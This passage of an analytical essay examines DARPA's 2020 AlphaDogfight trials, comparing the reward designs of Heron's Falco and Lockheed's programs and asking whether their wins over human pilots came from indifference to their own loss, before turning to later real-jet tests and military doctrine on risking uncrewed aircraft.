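Pope and colleagues do not list collision among the ways to lose, and DeMay and colleagues mention no penalty for it. Training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to fire from more than 135° off the target's tail (a head-on shot is 180°). Aviation Week reported that the simulator did not enforce these limits. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the contest for DARPA, said that both aircraft in the match against a human pilot "were violating routinely". The Center for Public Integrity,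 a nonprofit newsroom, reported that the winning program sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. The contest therefore allowed near misses, but these accounts do not establish whether a program could ram its opponent without losing.

### Heron's program

Heron Systems, a company of about thirty people, built the winning program, Falco. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview*, Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, said the company had started with the learning method soft actor-critic, which Lockheed also used, but had stopped making progress with it. In early 2020 Heron switched to proximal policy optimization, a method that limits how far each update can change a program's behaviour, and more or less restarted training.

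Heron trained Falco for about five weeks against a league of 102 other programs, which differed in their reward functions, ways of controlling the aircraft and neural network designs. The published figures for Falco's total experience are rough at best. Darcey put it at 31 years of flight. Aviation Week reported "billions of dogfights", but a billion fights in 31 years would last about a second each. Darcey thought the figure of four billion behind such reports counted time steps of a tenth of a second, which would add up to only about 13 years.

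According to Darcey, the reward function was simple and depended mainly on how directly the aircraft pointed at its opponent and how far away the opponent was, with "some other things built off of that". Nobody programmed Falco to attack head-on. Darcey thinks the programs in the league became so good at conventional dogfighting that they could rarely get behind one another, and many fights ended in draws. Some then began to win by firing at the merge, the moment when two fighters first pass each other and a close fight begins. Heron kept the programs that won most often, which were those that made forward-quarter gun attacks.

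How much weight Falco gave to losing its own aircraft is unknown. Darcey mentioned no penalty for being hit, although the "other things" could have included one. Even without a penalty, losing the aircraft would have counted for something, because Heron selected programs by how often they won. Falco also did not depend entirely on the head-on attack. In some of its fights against both Lockheed's program and the human pilot, when the opponent avoided the first pass, Falco manoeuvred behind it and fired from there.

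Falco moved its controls only about ten times a second, while many of its competitors seemed to use the full fifty. Benjamin Bell, its lead developer, told Aviation Week that Heron had aimed for smooth control, which helped the program hold the aircraft's nose steady on a target. Heron also worked on keeping the aircraft above the hard deck. In earlier trials its programs had gone below 1,000 feet in almost half the fights where they were on the defensive, and the company wanted this never to happen in the final.

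Falco had 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs, according to the Center for Public Integrity. It won 93% of the fights that produced a winner. In the semifinal, it beat the program from Aurora Flight Sciences 17 to 2.

### Lockheed's program

Lockheed's entry, PHANG-MAN, consisted of four neural networks. Three of them, called sub-policies, could each fly a whole fight but had learned to pursue different goals. The fourth, the selector, chose which of them flew and could change its choice ten times a second.

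The *control zone* sub-policy maneuvered to get behind the opponent and stay in a region where the opponent could not escape it. It gained points for a good position and lost points for coming too close. The penalty applied only when it was behind the opponent, where it might overshoot, so it did not discourage head-on near collisions.

The other two sub-policies, the *aggressive shooter* and the *conservative shooter*, received no points for being behind the opponent, so both learned to attack from any direction, including head-on. They differed mainly in how distance affected their scores. As the aggressive shooter closed from 2,900 feet to 1,000 feet, the weight on having the opponent in its sights doubled from 2 to 4. The weight on being in the opponent's sights also doubled at close range. The aggressive shooter learned to take the most damaging shots, even if they left it open to a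 counterattack. The conservative shooter had a weight of 3 on both at every distance. It tried to keep an attacking position even if each shot did little damage, and it worked harder than the aggressive shooter to escape long-range fire.

The selector had weights of 5 for holding the opponent in its sights and −5 for being in the opponent's. It also received a small penalty for pointing away from the opponent and another for flying too low. On the face of it, damage taken counted exactly as much as damage dealt. But the formulas that Pope and colleagues publish apply the penalty more widely than the reward. The reward required the opponent to be within one degree of the aircraft's nose, while the penalty began when the aircraft was within two degrees of the opponent's nose. Distance made a bigger difference, as the values from those formulas show:

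| Distance in feet | Actual damage per second | Selector's reward for having the opponent in its sights | Selector's penalty for being in the opponent's sights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3,500 | 0 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

At 2,000 feet, the reward and penalty in the selector's score balanced. At 800 feet, two aircraft pointing straight at each other did equal damage, but the selector's score fell by about 4.9 points at every step. The penalty also applied at 3,500 feet, where the opponent couldn't yet do any damage. Lockheed's program therefore had a stronger incentive to avoid being hit than the weights of 5 and −5 suggest, especially at the short distances where hits did the most damage.

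The selector and the sub-policies had no separate penalty for being shot down. Their own-loss weight came from the penalty for being in the opponent's sights, which added up for as long as the danger lasted. It also depended on the discount on later rewards, which was 1% per step for each network. Because the sub-policies took fifty steps a second and the selector took ten, a hit five seconds away counted for about 8% of its full value to a sub-policy and about 60% to the selector.

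Lockheed gave both aircraft ten times their normal health while training the two shooters, because fights often ended very soon after the first hit and gave them little practice at shooting and being shot at. None of the networks received the opponent's remaining health as an input, so the program could not press harder when its opponent was nearly destroyed. Pope and colleagues suspect that these two choices led the program to favour a good position later over damage now, and to fail to finish some fights it had nearly won.

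### Which sub-policy did better

Pope and colleagues tested the two shooters against thirteen versions of the complete program, with 100 fights in each pairing. They then identified the two most aggressive versions, which won most often by shooting, and the three most defensive, which lost least often. The conservative shooter won an average of 28 fights against the aggressive versions and 22 against the defensive ones. The aggressive shooter won an average of 19 and 22, respectively.

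So caution did better than aggression against an aggressive opponent, and about as well against a defensive one. However, these averages come from very few opponents, all versions of Lockheed's program. The version Lockheed entered in the final belongs to both groups. The differences of three and six wins are also small enough for chance to explain some of them. At most, the results suggest that the best level of aggression depends on the opponent.

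The best sub-policy also depended on the starting position. In tests against scripted opponents and earlier versions of Lockheed's program, the aggressive shooter did better if it began with an advantage, while the control zone sub-policy did better from a neutral start, where positioning counted for more. This is a good reason to have a selector. Against every opponent in the evaluation, the complete program did at least as well as its best single sub-policy, and often much better.

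### The final between the two programs

Lockheed's program beat PhysicsAI's 13 to 2 in its semifinal and then met Heron's Falco. The two programs fought twenty times from neutral starting positions, and Falco won 16 to 4. DeMay and colleagues say accurate forward gun attacks were "key to Heron's success".

In most of these fights Lockheed's program did not survive the first head-on exchange, though Falco often had little health left afterwards. Lockheed's program had its opponent in its sights 7% more often, but generally from further away, so each hit did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, where the selector's reward for a hit had almost disappeared, it seemed to stop attacking and manoeuvre for the next exchange, while Falco kept attacking. When Lockheed's program did survive the first exchange, it could usually get into a better position than Falco and keep it.

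### The fights against human pilots

The pilot who faced Falco appeared only under his call sign, Banger. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the instructor course at the Air Force's Weapons School, which trains its best pilots to teach others. He sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. To partly offset Falco's perfect information, a symbol showed him the opponent's position when it was out of view, and the display flashed red when he was being hit. He did not experience the heavy g-forces of a real dogfight.

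The five fights began from neutral positions at different altitudes. In the first four, Falco made quick kills around the merge. DeMay and colleagues say that Banger used tactics close to standard F-16 manoeuvres, although the Center for Public Integrity reported that he had watched Falco's earlier fights and tried to evade its attacks. Banger told Aviation Week that training rules build habits into pilots. He said he might not be comfortable flying where he could hit something or taking a head-on shot, "and the AI would exploit that".

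Banger could learn between fights, but Falco could not because the rules froze every program during the event. For the fifth fight, Banger changed his approach. He turned sharply out of the plane the two aircraft were manoeuvring in, survived the early passes and took the fight down towards the hard deck, where Heron's earlier programs had often failed. Falco stayed above 1,000 feet and eventually won that fight as well.

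Banger did not fire a shot in the five fights, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In this simulator, that means he never got Falco into his cone. Aviation Week reported that the whole match took about ten minutes. Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, wrote that the program won all five rounds in under two minutes, which is consistent with Aviation Week's figure if he meant each round.

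Falco won decisively in a narrow test, with one pilot, one opponent at a time and no missiles. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reported that Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, praised Falco's "superhuman aiming ability" but said the trials were by no means "definitive" about what AI pilots could do. Darcey readily agreed that Falco had a great advantage over the human, and said the aim had been to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously.

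Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the Weapons School's F-16 instructor course 5 to 0. Pope and colleagues do not name the pilot, who may have been Banger. They say that their program took aggressive shots from head-on and from the side, and took advantage whenever the pilot mistakenly gave up a good position. A program with a substantial penalty for being hit could therefore also win every fight against an expert human while making head-on attacks.

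Some later writers give a different score for Falco's match. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, says the AI beat the human 15 to 0, without explaining the figure. DARPA, DeMay and colleagues, and the slides of Javorsek's 2021 talk *Air Combat Simulation and Training* all give the score as 5 to 0. Scharre may have combined several matches, but the figure could equally be a mistake. Pope and colleagues say each of the top four teams could play a best-of-five match against a Weapons School graduate, and three clean sweeps would make 15 wins. However, the organisers' and Lockheed's accounts describe only two sweeps, Heron's and Lockheed's, which make 10 wins, and Scharre credits all 15 to a single program.

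## Whether the simulated wins came from having nothing to lose

A popular explanation of Falco's five wins is that the program, unlike Banger, had nothing to lose. The Center for Public Integrity wrote that Falco "isn't constrained by self-preservation instincts". A Navy squadron commander, writing in The War Zone, thought an AI approaching the merge "would not waste any brain cells on self-preservation". If they are right, an air force could gain a similar advantage in real combat by leaving self-preservation out of its software.

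There is a good case that the simulated wins came from having nothing to lose. Falco won its first four fights against Banger with quick kills around the merge, using forward-quarter gun attacks that training rules forbid. A program trained to stay well clear of its opponent could not have fought this way. Banger said afterwards that he might be uncomfortable with such attacks and that the AI would exploit this. Colonel Javorsek, who managed the contest, agreed that the programs were exploiting the limits that human pilots observe. *Let's Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (The Aviationist, 2020) quotes him as calling this "exactly what we want", because AI could explore tactics that pilots reject as too risky.

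But this explanation combines three possible causes: human pilots train under rules that leave them unprepared for head-on attacks, a program feels no fear, and the simulator may not have penalized collisions. Only the absence of fear would be a lasting difference between a program and a person in a war, because pilots could change their habits with practice and a real collision would destroy an aircraft whatever the simulator allowed.

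### Training habits

Air forces have good reason for their training rules. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, cited dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the previous few decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The 500-foot limit is also useful in combat because a pilot who destroys an opponent at very close range may fly into the debris.

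According to the Navy commander, most pilots have no habit of attempting a forward-quarter gun attack as they approach the merge, because the rules stop them from practising it. The commander adds that practice fights tend to continue after an exchange of shots, so that crews learn to recover from a bad position. Pilots sometimes arrive at the debriefing pleased with their gun footage, then learn that the opponent had hit them first. These fights reward the pilot who ends up in the better position, whereas the 2020 simulator often rewarded whoever did the most damage in the first few seconds.

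Banger's flying fits this account. C.W. Lemoine, a former F-16 pilot whose video analysis The Aviationist summarises, thought Banger flew a standard F-16 plan. Banger manoeuvred for a later shot from behind and didn't try to shoot head-on, even when he had the chance. Before the fifth fight, he said the "standard things" fighter pilots do weren't working, and he then survived the early passes for the first time.

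This is fairly strong evidence that habit contributed to the first four losses, but weaker evidence that it decided them, because Banger also lost after changing his approach. However, he had only a few minutes to adapt. A rematch after several weeks of practising head-on attacks would have been a much better test, but the published accounts don't include one.

### Fear

Banger was sitting in a chair and a collision could not have hurt him, so fear of death cannot directly explain why he and Falco fought differently. Fear could have had an indirect effect through his habits, which came from training rules that exist because real flying is dangerous. He may also have worried about losing in front of a large audience, but that would have given him a reason to try whatever worked.

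The contest is therefore weak evidence of how a frightened pilot would do against a program. Real danger might make a pilot turn away sooner, which would help the program. It might also discourage the program's owner from using head-on attacks, since the owner would lose an aircraft in every collision.

The relevant difference in the simulator was own-loss weight. Banger could have brought a high one with him from real flying. Falco's is unknown.

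### Collisions in the simulator

The published rules do not list collision as a way to lose. If collisions carried no penalty, training would have discouraged them only where a crash would have stopped Falco from winning. This would have lowered the weight Falco gave to losing its own aircraft in a collision, whatever it learned about gunfire.

The damage formula gives a rough estimate of how much this freedom helped. Suppose two aircraft are on an exact collision course, closing at 1,200 feet per second, and the attacker aims perfectly until it has to turn away. Suppose also that a turning aircraft immediately accelerates sideways at nine times the force of gravity. Damage of 1 destroys an undamaged opponent.

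| Minimum passing distance | Who turns away | Distance at which the turn must begin | Damage done before the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody before 500 feet | 500 feet | 1.04 |
| 100 feet | Both aircraft | 700 feet | 0.88 |
| 100 feet | Attacker only | 1,000 feet | 0.67 |
| 500 feet | Both aircraft | 1,600 feet | 0.34 |
| 500 feet | Attacker only | 2,200 feet | 0.10 |

A real aircraft would need time to roll before turning, so these figures overstate the attacker's performance. They still suggest that a 500-foot limit would have removed most of the value of a head-on attack, and a 100-foot limit much less. At a slower closing speed of 1,000 feet per second, if both aircraft turned away, an attacker could still destroy its opponent in one pass with a 100-foot limit but not with a 500-foot one.

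Falco's near misses show that it wasn't bound by the 500-foot rule used in human training, but they don't show that it had nothing to lose from a crash. The rule requires that much distance because people misjudge distances and react slowly. A program that could control its aircraft very precisely might reasonably accept a 100-foot margin, even if it put a high priority on avoiding a collision.

The simulations may have left out other losses too. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who later managed DARPA's air combat programme, said that AI consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but without rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. Engineers added those rules before the flight tests. An air force that wanted to reuse an aircraft would also have to count structural damage, even if the aircraft won every fight.

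### Better aim, information and flying

Falco also had advantages unrelated to having nothing to lose, and the most important was probably its aim. The Navy commander estimates that a pilot in a normal head-on merge has about three seconds to fire. In that time the pilot must judge the opponent's direction, the range and how far ahead to aim, while avoiding a collision. He considers this a low-probability shot for a human even without the training rules, so pilots may avoid it partly because it seldom works.

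Accurate aim can make a program look reckless. In the first example of the attack model, a pilot with a 0.3 chance of a kill should attack only if the own-loss weight is below 7.5. If better aim raises the chance of a kill to 0.9, the limit rises to 22.5. A program with that aim could therefore attack where a pilot would not, even if the weight it gave its own loss was up to three times the pilot's limit.

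Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, credited much of Falco's success against Lockheed's program to its aim. He told Aviation Week that the two aircraft often had their noses on each other and were both doing damage, and that Falco gained in the fractions of a second when Lockheed's aim slipped. "That's how we won a lot of those engagements," he said. Both sides accept the danger in such an exchange, so the steadier aim wins. Lockheed's figures only partly fit this explanation. Its program had Falco in its sights slightly more often than Falco had it, but usually from further away, so distance may have mattered as much as steadiness.

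Falco's aim depended on knowing exactly where its opponent was. At 1,000 feet, a cone that reaches one degree to either side has a radius of only about 17 feet, so an error of 20 feet in the opponent's estimated position could spoil the aim. The simulator gave each program its opponent's true position fifty times a second, whereas real sensors make errors. *The Future of Air Warfare*, an analysis from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, argues that perfect data made each kill a matter of reaction time at close quarters, which gave the AI a significant inherent advantage. Banger had a symbol to help him find Falco, but he still had to look, decide and move the controls.

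Marija Jovanovich, an Australian test pilot, doubts that the contest's unfairness alone decided the result. The rules also put Falco at a disadvantage, since it couldn't learn between fights and its simulated F-16 had performance limits that suit a human body. Her main explanation, in *An Australian Perspective on Alpha Dogfight* (2020), is that a dogfight after the merge is largely "a physics problem". Pilots solve it by intuition, while a sufficiently advanced machine can calculate with less error and should always win if other things are equal.

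This explains how a program could win without being bolder than its opponent, but it goes too far. Heron trained Falco without a model that predicted how the fight would develop, so Falco was not calculating in quite the way Jovanovich describes. Choosing how close to fly to an opponent is also a decision about risk, even if physics determines what happens next. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who then directed a robotics laboratory at Duke University, told FedScoop in *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight* that the contest was "totally AI theater". She suspected that DARPA chose dogfighting because it was exciting and relatively easy to program.

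Another advantage was in managing energy, meaning speed and height. Hard turns in a dogfight use up both, and the pilot then has to recover them. The Navy commander writes that even skilled pilots must give some attention to turning neither too hard nor too gently. He thought a program could check this constantly and would seldom waste speed or height. This would matter more in a long fight, such as Banger's last, than in one that ended at the first merge.

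That last fight included a prolonged turn near the hard deck at 9 g, nine times the normal force of gravity. In a real aircraft, Banger would have had to tense his legs and abdomen and control his breathing to stay conscious. He felt no g-force in the simulator, so physical endurance cannot explain Falco's win. A real fight would probably have given the program a further advantage.

The lack of physical sensation may still have put Banger at a disadvantage. The Aviationist points out that fighter pilots do not normally learn dogfighting in simulators, which lack the forces, noise and field of view that help them judge a fight. A keen player of flight games might have been more comfortable in the simulator than he was.

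The commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by Falco and none by Banger. He saw this as a hint that Falco was also good at avoiding being shot. A program that gave no weight to damage would have had less reason to learn this, although avoiding hits also helps an aircraft survive long enough to win. Banger's lack of valid attacks therefore counts somewhat against the idea that Falco was just more willing than he was to take hits in order to land them.

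### Comparing the fights

None of the other programs Falco fought felt fear or had a pilot's training habits, so neither factor can explain its record of 213 kills and 16 losses against them. Falco must have had better aim, better tactics or some other advantage over most of the field. That advantage probably also helped it against Banger, but the record doesn't show how much, since he had weaknesses that the programs lacked.

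The programs could still differ in how much weight they gave to their own loss. The final against Lockheed is the best evidence that this difference mattered. Lockheed's program seemed to stop attacking inside about 800 feet, while Falco continued. In a head-on pass at 1,200 feet per second, perfect aim from 3,000 feet down to 800 feet does 0.81 damage, which is not enough to destroy the opponent. Continuing to 500 feet adds about 0.24, which is just enough. Lockheed's program may therefore have lost some fights because it broke off a quarter of a second too early.

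Lockheed's program may have broken off early because it was trained with ten times the normal health, rather than because it was too cautious. With that much health, a program has little reason to use the last quarter-second of an attack, since the fight will probably continue. A program trained with the correct health might have pressed on even with the same penalty for being hit. The final shows that breaking off early was a mistake in this simulator, but not whether the mistake came from valuing survival too much.

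Lockheed's own 5–0 win over a human expert is the clearest evidence against the simple claim that the programs won because they had nothing to lose. Its program received a large penalty for being in an opponent's sights, but it still took aggressive head-on shots. A program therefore did not need to ignore damage to itself to beat an expert. However, Lockheed's penalty for coming too close applied only when its program was behind the opponent. Like Falco, it may have learned that a head-on collision carried no separate penalty.

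The two clean sweeps also can't show which program was stronger against humans, or whether the different weights they gave to their own loss had any effect, because neither program lost a fight to a human. Even a program with a 55% chance of winning each fight would win five in a row about 5% of the time, though Falco's 15 gun attacks to none suggest a much bigger advantage than that. Pope and colleagues believe their program could be a trustworthy wingman where self-preservation is "paramount" and head-on attacks are not feasible, but they didn't test it against a pilot under those conditions.

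Banger's fifth fight comes closest to such a test. He avoided an early head-on kill, but Falco still beat him in a longer contest of turning and energy. This was only one fight, however, and the accounts do not give the damage he had already taken when the long turn began.

These comparisons suggest that Falco's freedom to pass very close made its wins quicker, and possibly more frequent. They give little support to the idea that it won mainly because it had nothing to lose. Its aim and perfect information probably mattered at least as much, because a head-on attack achieves little if the shots miss.

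### When game-playing programs take risks

Scharre, who has compared AI programs across many games, finds that they adjust their risk-taking to the situation and can switch between extremes more readily than human players do. He thinks it is wrong to call them generally more aggressive than people. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, becomes conservative once it has a secure lead, because its aim is to win and the margin doesn't matter. AlphaZero sacrifices chess pieces early for a long-term advantage. The poker program Libratus sometimes bet twenty times the size of the pot.

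His most relevant example is OpenAI Five, a group of programs that played the battle game Dota 2. Human players are often cautious when their character has little health left. OpenAI's researchers noted that their programs seemed to be very good at judging when an attack in that condition was worth the risk. The human players weren't in any physical danger either. They may have been too cautious out of habit, or because they couldn't judge the odds as accurately. Both explanations could also apply to Banger.

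This view has a limit, because a program can adjust its risk-taking only to what it can observe and what its training has rewarded. Lockheed's program, for example, could not tell when its opponent was nearly destroyed. Scharre also notes that programs often learn an inferior strategy because it is easier to discover. The head-on attack may have been such a strategy, good enough to beat everyone in the contest but not necessarily the best way to fight.

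### Tests with real aircraft

The first dogfights between an AI-controlled fighter and a human-piloted one took place over Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2023. Software flew the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16, against an ordinary F-16. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the programs that won in simulation had not yet learned to follow training rules or to avoid overstressing the aircraft. The X-62A had to obey such limits. It began with defensive flying and moved on to attacks, including nose-to-nose passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That was probably their closing speed.

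Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but never had to take over. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) cites a DARPA video's claim that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Officials withheld the win–loss record on national security grounds. The fights therefore show that software can take part in a head-on engagement within the safety limits, but not how those limits affect its chances of winning.

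Falco's style of attack would have had little effect at 2,000 feet. In the 2020 simulator, an aircraft closing at 1,200 feet per second and turning away at that distance could do only about 17% of the damage needed for a kill. If the X-62A's programs won, they must have done so in some other way.

Some of the simulated wins apparently came from the AI having nothing to lose. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against*, reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots by May 2024, when the two aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other. Secretary Kendall described the contest as roughly even. If safety rules removed much of the AI's advantage, we would expect its 5–0 result in simulation to become roughly even in the air. But the software, pilots and aircraft had also changed, and real flight is harder to predict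 than a simulator. Kendall was also giving his impression, and no scores were published to support it.

In a reported Chinese test, by contrast, researchers at an aerodynamics centre in Sichuan flew two small uncrewed aircraft against each other, one controlled by AI and the other by a person on the ground. According to Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*, the AI won in about 90 seconds. The human moved first, but the AI anticipated this and stayed close behind. The human then dived, hoping the AI would follow and crash, but it waited in a good position for the other aircraft to pull up.

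The researchers listed freedom from fear and physical strain among AI's advantages. In their test, however, the human flew from the ground and faced no physical danger or strain either. The AI won by getting behind its opponent, and it avoided a dangerous dive. This single reported fight is mild evidence that a program can beat a person through prediction and positioning alone, though steering a small aircraft remotely may have deprived the human of useful information.

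In more recent American tests, AI agents have begun to fly without the advantage of perfect information. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports that AI agents flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts in eight flights, using data from a pod that detects other aircraft by their heat. An intercept is simpler than a dogfight, but these flights show software approaching a target with imperfect sensor data. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a modified F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a pilot who could take back control with a switch. By September, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range.

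Developers are now concentrating on combat beyond visual range, where aircraft use long-range missiles. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter in an exercise of this kind with software from the German company Helsing. By November 2026 Saab had done the same with its own AI agents, according to Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) describes a test on 26 October in which two American FQ-44As, prototypes of the collaborative combat aircraft, flew coordinated long-range combat manoeuvres over Nevada. An operator on the ground gave general instructions, and the software determined how to carry them out.

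None of these reports gives a score against human pilots. The flights can't test the explanation of Falco's wins either, because opponents many miles apart are in little danger of colliding. The comparable risk at long range is that flying closer to an enemy for a better missile shot also gives the enemy a better shot. Putting a low weight on losing one's own aircraft could matter a great deal there, but forward-quarter gun attacks provide little evidence of how much.

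### A comparison with drone racing

In drone racing, pilots fly small, fast drones through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. A crash can end the race but doesn't endanger the pilot. In 2023 Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues reported in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that their program, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Swift flew a real drone using the drone's own sensors.

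Swift's reward function penalised crashing, so it had more reason to protect its drone than the published rules gave Falco. Swift's human opponents had no fear of injury and had practised the same task for years, but it still won more often than it lost. This suggests that programs can beat expert humans at fast, precise flying when neither fear nor unsuitable training habits hold the humans back.

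This is only an inference about dogfighting. Racing drones don't shoot at each other, and Swift ignored its opponent's position. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that it could therefore take too much risk when it was ahead and too little when it was behind, which is the opposite of the careful adjustment that Scharre describes. Swift's narrower margin of victory may also indicate how much Falco gained from perfect information, but the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

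### The missing experiment

A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train copies of the same program under different rules. One copy would learn under the 2020 rules. Another would lose the fight if it collided with its opponent, and a third would also have to obey the training rules on distance and firing angle. The network, opponents, control rate and length of training would stay the same. Because training involves chance, researchers would need to repeat it several times for each version.

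All the versions would fight the same programs and the same human pilots. If the version that counted a collision as a loss still won as often as the original, indifference to collisions did not explain the original's wins. If it won far less often, the claim that the original won because it had nothing to lose would have much stronger support. If wins fell only under the training rules, the advantage came from being free to fly closer than 500 feet, which a program that cared about survival could also do.

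If some of the human pilots practised head-on attacks beforehand, comparing their results with those of the other pilots would show the effect of habit. Another version of the program could receive position data with realistic errors, to test how much its success depended on perfect information.

The researchers would also have to decide how to score a collision. In a fight between identical aircraft, a collision would naturally count as a loss for both sides. But if an expendable drone collided with a crewed fighter, the drone's owner might consider it a success. Testing several penalties for the program's own loss would therefore be more informative than testing one, because it would show how quickly the program's tactics changed as the penalty grew and whether a large enough penalty made it too cautious to win.

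No published study appears to have done all this. The closest evidence comes from Pope and colleagues, who tested successive versions of Lockheed's program in 300 fights each against a standard set of opponents. The first version won 52 more fights than it lost. The second won 56 more than it lost, using a new control zone sub-policy trained with a penalty for getting too close. The penalty did no great harm. But it applied only to approaches from behind, and the new sub-policy also moved the controls 50 times a second instead of 10, which may have hidden any effect of the penalty.

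In a later version, the Lockheed team dropped two penalties from the selector's score, one for flying too low and one for pointing away from the opponent. This version finished with 91 more wins than losses, compared with 119 and 126 more for two versions that used the same sub-policies and kept both penalties. Removing the safety penalty did not make the program more successful here. Again, too many things changed at once to say why, including the mix of starting positions in training, and the sub-policies had still learned to avoid the ground.

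Other researchers have built some of the necessary parts. In *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (2021), an aircraft can shoot down its opponent only from beyond a minimum collision range. This rule removes the reward for attacking from too close but does not itself penalize a crash. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep an aircraft within set limits. In September 2024, the software passed all 14 of its tests on the X-62A, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

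Similar software could perhaps force an existing dogfighting program to keep its distance. That would be quicker than retraining, but it could make the limit look more damaging than it is, because a program that had learned to attack head-on would keep trying to, and the safety software would keep interrupting it. Scharre reports that OpenAI's researchers had to alter their Dota 2 programs every time the game's rules changed. A program that had practised with the limit from the start might find other ways to win.

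The experiment would be affordable. The 2020 contest ran on an open-source flight simulator, and Lockheed's team published its reward functions. The team needed up to a month to train each sub-policy and up to a week to train the selector, and one large cloud computer with eight graphics processors could handle a training run. About 80 fights per version against a given opponent would be enough to reliably distinguish an 80% chance of winning from a 60% chance. Programs can fight that many quickly, but human pilots would take much longer. The pilots would also keep learning as they fought, so the researchers would have to vary the order in which each pilot met the versions.

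## What doctrine and law say about risking, defending and supervising uncrewed weapons

A reward function can determine how much a program values its own aircraft. Once in service, the aircraft is also subject to its commander's orders, which set how much danger a mission justifies, when the aircraft may shoot to protect itself, and when it must turn back.

### The acceptable level of risk

American air commanders assign a mission an *acceptable level of risk*, from low to high, so that crews know how much they should be prepared to lose to achieve the result. When the level is low, a crew should break off once the enemy seriously threatens it, but it may press on when the level is high.

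Before they take off, crews choose tactics to suit the level of risk. The American services' shared list of radio code words includes two such tactics for missile combat. A low level of risk favours "skate" (launch and leave), in which the pilot fires and then turns away. In "banzai" (launch and decide), the pilot fires, keeps closing, and chooses later whether to stay in the fight.

In the attack model, the level is the maximum acceptable value of q, the chance of losing the aircraft. A commander might accept a one-in-fifty chance of losing a crewed fighter on a routine strike, but a one-in-three chance of losing an uncrewed jet on the same strike. A formation with both would then need a separate level for each.

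However, the two levels are not independent. Suppose the pilot has a 2% chance of being shot down with an uncrewed jet scouting ahead, and a 10% chance without it. If the commander values the pilot's safe return at 100, the jet's survival is worth 8 for protecting the pilot alone. That could easily be more than the jet itself is worth, so a commander who considered only its price would be too willing to lose it.

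Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for weapon safety, removing the crew can greatly change the official assessment of risk. The standard grades accidents by their worst result. Any death is catastrophic, the highest of four grades, and so is a financial loss of $10 million or more. A loss below $100,000 is negligible. If nobody is hurt, the loss of a $35,000 LUCAS drone is therefore negligible, while the loss of a $25 million collaborative combat aircraft gets the same grade as a fatal crash. The standard covers accidents, not enemy fire, but a commander who reasoned the same way would use one-way drones very freely and be much more careful with the larger jets.

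US Army aviation regulations require more senior officers to approve riskier missions. If a unit measures risk mainly by the danger to its crews, more junior officers will tend to approve its uncrewed missions.

The main public texts have no special rule on who may order a machine to be sacrificed. The most important American one is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It controls which autonomous weapons the armed forces may develop and field, and leaves the decision to sacrifice one to the ordinary chain of command. Apart from resistance to cyberattack, it mentions survivability only in a rule that the services must test a weapon properly even if it has no formal survivability requirement, so a manufacturer can't skip tests because the weapon is disposable. General Jobe's remark that commanders in the field would decide on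 one-way trips for collaborative combat aircraft is consistent with this.

The RAF's three tiers rank aircraft by how readily the service can accept their loss, but do not assign the decision to a particular officer. British military air-safety regulations make named senior officers personally answerable for risk to life. But the regulations' definition of air safety excludes survival against an enemy, so these officers have to consider the people an uncrewed aircraft might fall on, but do not have to consider whether it will be shot down. China's 2022 working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons covers human control over attacks, but not the sacrifice of machines.

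### Decoy, forward sensor and shooter

Air forces have three main jobs in mind for collaborative combat aircraft, and each implies a different attitude to loss.

A decoy draws fire, and its destruction can be a success because the enemy has used a missile and perhaps revealed a launcher. A forward sensor flies ahead with its radar on, which gives away its position but lets the crewed fighters behind it stay silent. It is useful only while it survives. A shooter carries missiles closer to the enemy than a pilot would want to go. It has to reach its firing position, but its loss matters much less to that fight once its missiles are gone. A sensible own-loss weight for a shooter would therefore fall during the mission, unless the air force needed the aircraft again the next day.

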